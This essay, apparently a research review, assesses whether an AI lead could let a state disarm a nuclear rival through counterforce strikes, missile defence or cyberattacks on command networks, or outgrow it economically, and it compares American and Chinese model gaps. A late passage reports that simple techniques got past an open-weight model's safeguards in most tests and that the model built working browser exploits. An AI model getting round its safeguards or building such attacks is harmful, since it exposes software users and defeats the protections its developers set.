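Accepting some damage makes the attacker's task much easier. With the same 99 per cent success rate, the chance that no more than two of the 100 targets survive is about 92 per cent. The attack would still be a terrible gamble if a surviving target was a submarine, which can carry many nuclear warheads.

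### The case that AI could make a strike feasible

More accurate missiles have already made silos more vulnerable. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a reinforced silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

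An attacker can now also send more warheads against each silo. Planners used to limit themselves to two ballistic missile warheads per target, because one explosion could destroy the next warhead as it arrived. Press says that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If each warhead has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 per cent chance and three have a 99.9 per cent chance. The third warhead therefore raises the chance of destroying all 100 silos from about 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. A country that relied on silos alone could no longer be confident of retaliating unless it launched on warning.

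Extra warheads are little help against a truck or submarine that the attacker cannot find. Lieber and Press think better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors are making these harder to hide too. They point out that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), critics reply that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are vulnerable. Lieber and Press themselves thought the strongest nuclear powers could still protect their forces and expected only weaker ones to struggle.

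Pimpale goes further. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike and that AI could remove it. The attacker would need large constellations of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In the past, its rival could offset such spending cheaply by building more missiles. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI lowered the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the rival would spend ten times as much on each added missile as the attacker would spend to stop it.

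That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. A much richer leader might still win at that price, but its rival could keep up by matching the leader's spending.

The accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies that Pimpale uses as evidence, also fall short of showing that AI could cut costs tenfold. Research and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of their spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale does expect savings there, since much of production is engineering work. His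 example is a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it would in a century at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired.

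Pruet and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment and say that nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science. A tenfold increase is also a demanding assumption. Pimpale acknowledges in a longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. If sea trials and other physical work took up a fifth of a programme's time and could not be shortened, the whole programme could go at most five times faster.

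### Testing and deception

Fearon thinks a reliable disarming strike is unlikely even with superintelligence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the attack would require thousands of uncertain steps and a vast amount of equipment to work as intended, and that it could not be realistically tested beforehand. He does not see how an AI system could reliably estimate its chance of success under those conditions.

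His objection applies to the example of 100 targets, where the attacker's prospects depended on the difference between success rates of 99 and 99.95 per cent. An attacker would need about 6,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below one in 2,000. It could simulate that many, but only by assuming that it already understood how its rival would respond.

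Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that better computers will not remove this uncertainty. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains two reasons he gives in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). First, some of the attacker's data will be wrong, perhaps because the rival planted it, and deciding what to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, each new source has to be reconciled with all the others, and Geist argues that the computing power needed for this grows faster than anyone can provide it. He also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. A review of the book (Karadeniz, 2025) describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception.

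Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, admires the book but identifies two limits to the argument about computation. The argument applies to the worst case, and real situations may be easier. An approximate answer may also take far less computing than a perfect one. That answer would be good enough for many military purposes, but a disarming strike that relied on a system that found 95 of 100 launchers would leave five. Winter-Levy considers the problem extremely hard, but he is also unsure that it is beyond very advanced AI.

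Press accepts that early AI systems were easy to fool, but argues that machine learning is best at detecting faint patterns in noise and that the systems will improve as they train on more data about submarines and launchers. Lin, however, sees a lasting advantage for the defender. A country knows its own forces and can test decoys and other countermeasures against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet.

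Fearon also objects that if people may credit a superintelligence with any ability that physics allows, they can always imagine one that defeats the latest defence. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but adds that the country might then have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

### Failures that affect many targets at once

In the example of 100 targets, success against one had no effect on success against another. An attack on a command network would break that assumption. Suppose the whole strike depends on disabling the network, which works 99 times in 100. When it works, none of the rival's weapons can fire, and when it fails, all of them can. On average one target in 100 still survives, but the chance of complete success rises from 37 to 99 per cent. Failure becomes much less likely, but it would leave the rival with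 its whole arsenal instead of, most likely, a few weapons.

Shared causes of failure can also make a strike less reliable than it looks. Suppose the attacker estimates from exercises that it has a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each target, and so a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. If there is also a one-in-five chance that its tracking system has a flaw that the rival has learned to exploit, the chance of complete success falls to about 76 per cent. Firing more warheads would not help, because the flaw would send them all to the wrong places.

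An attack on one part of a nuclear force can also alert the rest. If the rival notices an intrusion into its command network, it may move its launchers out of their bases or fire before the main attack begins. Either response would lower the attacker's chances against every target at once.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way AI might help disable a command network, and also the most uncertain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, notes in the same interview that the American network alone has more than 150 systems. An attacker could not test its software on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons are not connected to a network and can work with very old technology.

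Fearon points out that disabling a command network would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack a warning system outright. He expects AI-discovered flaws to confuse or delay the victim's response. A delay of a few minutes could help the attacker against every target at once, but it would not by itself disarm the victim.

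### What missile defence changes

Missile defence would allow the attacker to miss some of its targets. Pimpale considers it the element that makes the whole scheme viable. Suppose each surviving target launches one missile and the attacker can stop 90 per cent of missiles. A missile gets through only if both the strike and the defence fail. If the strike has a 99 per cent chance of success against each of 100 targets, defence raises the chance that nothing gets through from 37 to about 90 per cent. To make that chance 95 per cent, the strike would have to succeed against each target about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.95 per cent without defence.

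A submarine is much harder to defend against because it carries many missiles. Russian submarines armed with Bulava missiles carry 16 each. If one submarine survived and fired them all, a defence that stopped 90 per cent of missiles would have only a 19 per cent chance of stopping all 16. Interception failures may also have a common cause, since a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool others of the same design.

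Existing defences fall far short of even this. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. He thinks AI could make it affordable to add thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. An orbital system needs so many because its interceptors keep moving, and only a few are within reach of any launch site at a given moment. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors. A rival could overwhelm such a system by firing many missiles at once from a small area.

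Press agrees that no defence will be impenetrable, but argues that it need not be if it only has to stop the weapons that survive a disarming strike. New American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as their predecessors, so a few ships can now protect an area the size of a continent.

Fearon replies that a country facing a near-perfect missile defence would find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to its development of one such weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances. An attacker would therefore also need to block every other route into its own country, and Fearon doubts that it could ever estimate its chances of doing so.

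### Whether the follower has time to respond

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Critics of the disarming scenario assume that a threatened country will improve its defences. Pimpale agrees that it will try, but he thinks the leading country could use AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead could gain the ability to disarm a rival in two to five years. For Winter-Levy, the question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt.

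Some countermeasures need little time or technology. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest, because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port. A government that felt threatened could send more of them out. It could also cover roads with netting or build decoy trucks without advanced AI. New submarines and silos would take years, but so would the attacker's satellites and interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats the Trump administration's three-year estimate for its planned Golden Dome missile shield as optimistic.

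Large construction projects are also hard to hide, so the follower would probably notice them. Pimpale suggests that a leader could even build its forces openly, hoping the follower would give in without a war, although this would give the follower more time to respond. The follower would have less warning if the leader only became better at analysing data it already collected. Winter-Levy warns that the follower might not know such a breakthrough had happened.

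The Cold War shows that a vulnerability can last for years. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realise, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. A secret American study in 1983 also suggested that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. But the Soviet Union had several kinds of nuclear forces, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

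*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is useful only if it can develop its own AI. On this view, the United States probably could not disarm China, because Chinese AI would help improve China's forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but little AI of its own, so its position would weaken over time, and smaller nuclear powers would be weaker still. Fearon argues that a country could remain dangerous without advanced AI. His case is strong for the next several years, when decoys and dispersal could keep an attacker uncertain. It is weaker over several decades, because a country without comparable AI would have to keep finding cheap ways to counter new methods of detection.

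Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and he thinks a disarming capability would take two to five years to build. These figures suggest that China would have time to respond. His scenario therefore requires the American lead to grow, which he thinks could happen once AI contributes more to its own development.

A follower with time to respond might still respond dangerously. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a threatened government might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore lead a state to abandon restraint on automated launch,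 even if the strike would have failed.

### Retaliation after an attempt to win

The risk of nuclear retaliation greatly raises the chance of success a power would need before trying to win for good. In the earlier example, dominance was worth 100 and a failed attempt led to an open race worth 10. The power would hold back if it put its chance of success below about 20 per cent. If failure instead brought nuclear retaliation and a loss of 1,000, it would hold back unless it put that chance above about 93 per cent. If the power had no missile defence and faced 100 independent targets, it would need a success rate of about 99.93 per cent on each to reach that threshold.

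Fearon thinks few leaders would deliberately attempt a disarming strike just because it had become more likely to succeed. He worries more about an intense crisis, in which each side might fear that the other was about to strike first.

A surviving nuclear force would not protect the follower from every loss. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. They expect a country that lost the AI race to lose much of its influence abroad but still be able to defend its own territory. The leader might therefore feel free to abandon restraint over lesser matters, such as wars between the two powers' allies.

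A state with an AI lead could not safely invade a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, or threaten the survival of its government. Fearon compares contests between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The rival could still punish the leader after the AI race ended, so the race would not be the last period in which the leader had reason for restraint.

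## Could an AI leader outgrow its rivals for good?

A leader that could not disarm its rival might still outgrow it. If AI made the leader's economy grow faster and faster, the follower could keep its territory and nuclear weapons but end up with a negligible share of world output. The leader would not have to attack, so the follower might never see a clear violation to retaliate against.

### How a fixed lag becomes a widening gap

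Suppose the follower's economy follows the same path as the leader's, one year behind. Under exponential growth, both economies grow by the same percentage every year. If that rate is 3 per cent, the leader's economy is always 3 per cent larger than the follower's.

Now suppose that growth speeds up. In a simple version, output equals 1 divided by the number of years left before some limit date. This formula can describe a period of accelerating growth, but no economy could follow it all the way to the limit date, when output would become infinite.

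| Time left for the leader | Leader's annual growth rate at that moment | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 5 years | 20% | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 2 times |
| About five weeks | 1,000% | 11 times |

The follower is still only a year behind, but the leader now achieves far more in a year.

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in August 2025, argues that AGI could cause growth of this kind once it automates physical as well as mental work. A country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest in the same way. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

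In his own example, the leader's economy begins 50 per cent larger than the follower's, which is a lead of about 14 years at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

The gap would close if the leader stopped growing. Suppose the leader in the table reached the limits of technology with five weeks left and stopped growing. It would then be 11 times larger than the follower, but a year later the follower would be just as large. Accelerating growth alone would therefore make the leader dominant for only about as long as the original lag. A leader that expected this would still have to think about how its rival might behave afterwards.

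### What the leader would have to do

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. If countries trade freely, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, therefore could not outgrow a bloc that included everyone else. Davidson concludes that the leader would first need more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks AI could raise a single country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the world total. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share. An alliance might not need such a rise. By Davidson's rounded figures, the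 United States and its main allies already produce 50.5 per cent of world output, although they would fall below half without Australia.

A leader would also struggle without its trading partners. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and a United States that cut itself off would have to rediscover the expertise of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output by two-thirds. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its economy could double in a year or even a week, it would soon recover. But the break might not hurt every country equally, and a leader that relied on foreign machinery could lose more than its rivals. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

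Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. AI may be just as hard to keep secret. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. He thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can also train their own models on the output of an AI system they rent, and foreign manufacturers can take a robot apart to learn how to copy it.

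Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to spread the technology abroad. AGI would give the United States abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. Davidson expects American AI systems to teach factory workers in, say, Germany to build better robots, which would then build the next generation of robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that were making the country richer.

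Diffusion would also have to keep accelerating to stop the leader's relative size from growing. In the example of accelerating growth, when one year remains, the leader is twice as large as a follower one year behind. For the leader to be still only twice as large when five weeks remain, the follower's lag would have to shrink to five weeks. Copying would need to speed up about as much as invention had, which is more plausible if the follower has powerful AI of its own than if it relies on human engineers.

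Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in a coup and using obedient AI to run the economy. He thinks it more likely that a US-led bloc would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending its export controls on AI chips. A Chinese-led bloc could try the same.

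Members of such a bloc might worry about being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. That prospect would favour restraint, though Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome the fear. A single country would have less to worry about, since its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

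To stay dominant after rapid growth ends, the leader would need something that its rivals could not copy. Davidson suggests the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep it after its rivals had caught up technologically. He leaves open whether a country could claim a larger share of space than it had of the world economy. Other countries might resist if they saw this coming. The claim about space is the most speculative part of his argument.

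### How a lead could feed on itself

A lead can widen even if growth does not accelerate with the size of an economy. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models other ways a lead could reinforce itself until the follower could no longer catch up. He tracks three gaps between two blocs: technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of their work AI does) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI).

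Each gap tends to close as the follower copies, adopts and builds. But the gaps also widen one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both make the leader richer, so it can afford the hardware it needs to use even more AI.

If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the outcome depends on four rates. Let *a* and *b* be the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close by themselves. Let *c* be the rate at which better technology widens the deployment gap, and *d* the rate at which wider deployment widens the technology gap. When both gaps tend to close, an early lead fades if

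*a* × *b* > *c* × *d*

and grows if *c* × *d* is larger.

Suppose both gaps would close at 20 per cent a year on their own, so that *a* × *b* is 0.04. If each gap adds to the other at a rate of 10 per cent, *c* × *d* is 0.01 and the lead fades. If each adds to the other at 30 per cent, *c* × *d* is 0.09, and two equal gaps grow at 10 per cent a year. Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the two economies is squared. A leader twice as rich as its follower would be four times as rich after seven years and about 100 times as rich after 19.

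A hardware shortage slows the leader down but does not always protect the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and energy, use more AI, learn from using it and become richer again. If the technology and hardware gaps would otherwise each close at 20 per cent a year, Sytsma's equations imply that this loop can sustain a lead only if extra investment in AI infrastructure reaches roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year. That figure assumes the strongest learning effect he considers. In the third quarter of 2025, companies worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure at an annual rate of about $410 billion, or roughly 0.4 per cent of world GDP.

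### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows what most of these rates would be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. Each simulation followed the two economies for 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months, after which its initial advantages faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations and slowly in the rest.

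In each scenario, the early lead eventually disappeared in 20 to 24 per cent of simulations. In many of the others, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower by year 20.

| Length of head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

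If the leader's income were 100 times the follower's, investing a tenth of it in hardware would mean spending as much each year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten. But a self-reinforcing lead need not become this extreme. In the simulations where the gap widened but did not reach 100-fold, the leader was about 30 per cent richer on average after 20 years.

To become 100 times richer than the follower in 20 years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates that by 2045, economies in which AI agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce would be growing at least 25 percentage points faster than economies that use AI only as a tool. But a follower that got the same kind of AI a year or two after the leader would be in a much better position than those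 tool-only economies.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma represents as a technology gap that widens by itself. These simulations took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap. Another 80 reached it more slowly through reinvestment in hardware. Only two reached it through the feedback between technology and deployment alone, because a leader on that path usually runs short of hardware.

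### Why the results are not probabilities

Most of the divergence in these results comes from the range Sytsma chose for the most important input, the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. He let it vary from closing at 30 per cent a year to widening at 50 per cent a year, with every value equally likely. The gap widens in five-eighths of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have included an intelligence explosion, and his equations guarantee that the lead grows in every one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to read the results as a roughly even chance that one power will become 100 times richer than the other.

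About 78 per cent of the simulations with an intelligence explosion reached a 100-fold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of the rest. More than half of the simulations without one converged. If someone accepted Sytsma's other ranges but saw only a one-in-five chance that the technology gap would widen by itself, the overall chance of a 100-fold gap would be about 20 per cent, instead of the 51 per cent across all his simulations. That one-in-five estimate would have to allow for diffusion, because an intelligence explosion that both powers shared might not widen the gap at all.

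The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the overall quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage would survive copying. He cites evidence for the second assumption but none for how much of the advantage would survive copying.

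He also seems to misapply the result. The calculation gives a fixed amount by which the leader's technology would improve faster than the follower's, but he uses it in the model as a rate at which the gap compounds. The two are equivalent only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. This matters more for small leads than for the most extreme outcomes, since a fixed advantage of that size would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years.

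Sytsma also assumes that catching up gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. He notes that if a wider gap gave the follower more to copy, some leads that grow without limit in his model would settle at a very large but finite size. He also assumes that AI can replace people at any task and that its owners keep control of it, though he finds that a decisive economic advantage could still arise if AI replaced human workers only imperfectly.

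Alliances, the use of force and most trade are missing. In reality, a follower could form a trading bloc, as in Davidson's argument, or attack the leader's data centres. Root's model of the race does allow the two powers to sabotage each other. Twenty years of uninterrupted growth would be much less likely if either power sabotaged the other.

### What a late response could achieve

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could recover after falling well behind. He returned to the simulations that ended in a 100-fold gap and had the follower respond from the moment the leader first became five times as rich. A fivefold gap would already be a drastic change for the United States and China, which according to Davidson produce about 25 and 20 per cent of world output.

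The follower could try what Sytsma calls full-stack denial, restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and limiting how quickly it can build infrastructure. Or it could try ecosystem containment, using technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Response once the leader is five times as rich | 100-fold gap prevented, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap prevented, without one |
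|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In simulations with an intelligence explosion where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. The figures without an explosion are less certain because they come from only about 80 simulations.

Denial's poor results against an intelligence explosion depend partly on how Sytsma defined it. Even strong denial lowers the rate at which the technology gap widens by only 6 percentage points a year, while in his simulations that rate could be as high as 50 per cent. Denial could therefore stop the gap from reinforcing itself only where that effect was already weak. Physical attacks on data centres might slow the leader much more. But Sytsma does not explain how a country with a fifth of the leader's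 income would enforce strong denial. It would have to control something that the leader could not easily make or buy elsewhere.

Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. His results support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly as the leader pulled ahead. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, but how forcefully the follower acted made a large difference. A follower facing a slower kind of lead might therefore be able to wait for better evidence, if it could still respond strongly later.

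### Economic size against nuclear weapons

Fearon objects, in the 2025 collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, that even a 100-fold gap might not let the leader overrun a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to defend itself depended heavily on its economy, population and allies. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States is far richer but has not been able to make North Korea stop developing those weapons.

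In his interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy makes a similar argument about Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited influence over issues that matter enough to Russia for it to risk nuclear war. Outgrowing a rival that kept a second-strike force would therefore not create a last period for restraint over threats to that rival's survival.

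A leader might, however, use its wealth to pay for a disarming strike later. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs ten times as much as the missile it stops. If the follower spent a tenth of its output on missiles, a leader with 15 times the follower's output would have to spend about 7 per cent of its own on interceptors to match them, but a leader with 100 times the output would have to spend only 1 per cent. The richer leader could win this contest even if AI never made interceptors cheaper.

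Missile defence would still not stop every kind of nuclear weapon. Fearon also doubts that better AI would quickly become military strength. New designs still need factories, and the people who build and run them have to make thousands of small decisions, often with conflicting interests. He suggests that the greatest military advantage may go to the country that most improves its defence industry, and he thinks such improvement depends more on the country's society and government than on AGI. Outgrowing a rival might therefore be a slow way to disarm it that gives the rival several chances to interfere.

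### When the follower would have to decide

Those chances would not last indefinitely. In the earlier example, where the gaps grow at 10 per cent a year, a leader that starts twice as rich becomes five times as rich after about eight years and 100 times as rich after 19. A follower that waited for the five-fold gap would have more than ten years before the gap reached 100-fold, or about two years if the gaps grew at 50 per cent a year. Pimpale warns that even sabotage would have to come early, because a leader far enough ahead would already have trained sufficiently capable AI.

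The follower would have only ambiguous evidence early on. In the example where output depends on the time left before a limit date, when ten years remain, the leader's output is only 1.1 times that of a follower one year behind. The same gap could exist between two economies growing at a steady 3 per cent, neither of which would leave the other behind. Faster growth in both countries would be a better warning than the gap. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly each economy adopts AI, how much it reinvests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use.

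Even these signs might not show whether diffusion would keep up. A follower that expected its leverage to shrink would have to choose between waiting and acting before it knew, perhaps years before the leader could disarm it. Restraint could therefore be in danger while the two economies were still close in size and each could do the other serious harm.

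## How long AI leads last

By public measures, the best Chinese AI models were only a few months behind the best American ones in late 2026. If a rival always caught up that quickly, the leader would have little time to disarm or outgrow it, and would have to deal with it again afterwards. But public measures leave out systems that developers haven't released, and a lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster.

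### Gaps between public models

Most measurements of AI leads compare open-weight models with closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

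Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched or beat its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

Kimi's 93-day lag includes the 29 days since its developer, Moonshot, published the weights, so the lag on publication day was 64 days. Moonshot had already started selling access to the model on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That was 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the score. A lag measured this way drops whenever the follower releases a stronger model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130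 and 95 days behind when their weights came out, so these releases give no sign that China is falling further behind.

Averages over longer periods are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

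The measured length of an AI lead can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the smaller figure may understate the gap.

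Hacking ability also seems to spread more slowly than general ability. The best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Pimpale's estimate of a seven-month American lead is therefore plausible for some abilities but high for others.

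### What developers keep private

Raschka warns that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. The real lead is the public gap plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own, and outsiders rarely know either delay. If the public gap is three months, the leader waited four months before release and the follower waited one, the real lead is six months.

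Anthropic openly held back one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced that the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help, and it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's simulated tests.

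Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's experiments support their main point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting a single model could no longer contain these abilities. Anthropic's real lead was longer than five months, however, since it must have built and tested Mythos before announcing it.

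### Why a few months can be a large lead

To judge what a lead in months means for ability, one must also know how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measure progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. They found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimate was seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay.

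At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a follower six months behind is 1.67 doublings behind, so the leader can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long. At the older pace, a six-month lead would have meant tasks only 1.8 times as long.

| Follower's lag | Leader's advantage in task length, doubling every 7 months | Leader's advantage, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
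| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

A three-month lag now leaves a follower about as far behind in task length as a six-month lag used to. The best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, while a follower six months behind would manage about eight and a half hours, or roughly one working day.

How serious a measured lag looks depends on the assumed pace of AI progress. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones and calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The calculation assumes that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor would be about 2.3.

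Whether a factor of two or three could decide a contest between states is a separate question. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels and doubt that being one level ahead would give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader might have to be at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. A six-month lead spans more levels when progress is faster, so it could be large enough at a fast pace but too small at a slow one. Nobody knows how to convert hours of software work into such levels, let alone into military power.

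### The pace inside a leading company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rare view of progress that public models do not yet show. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

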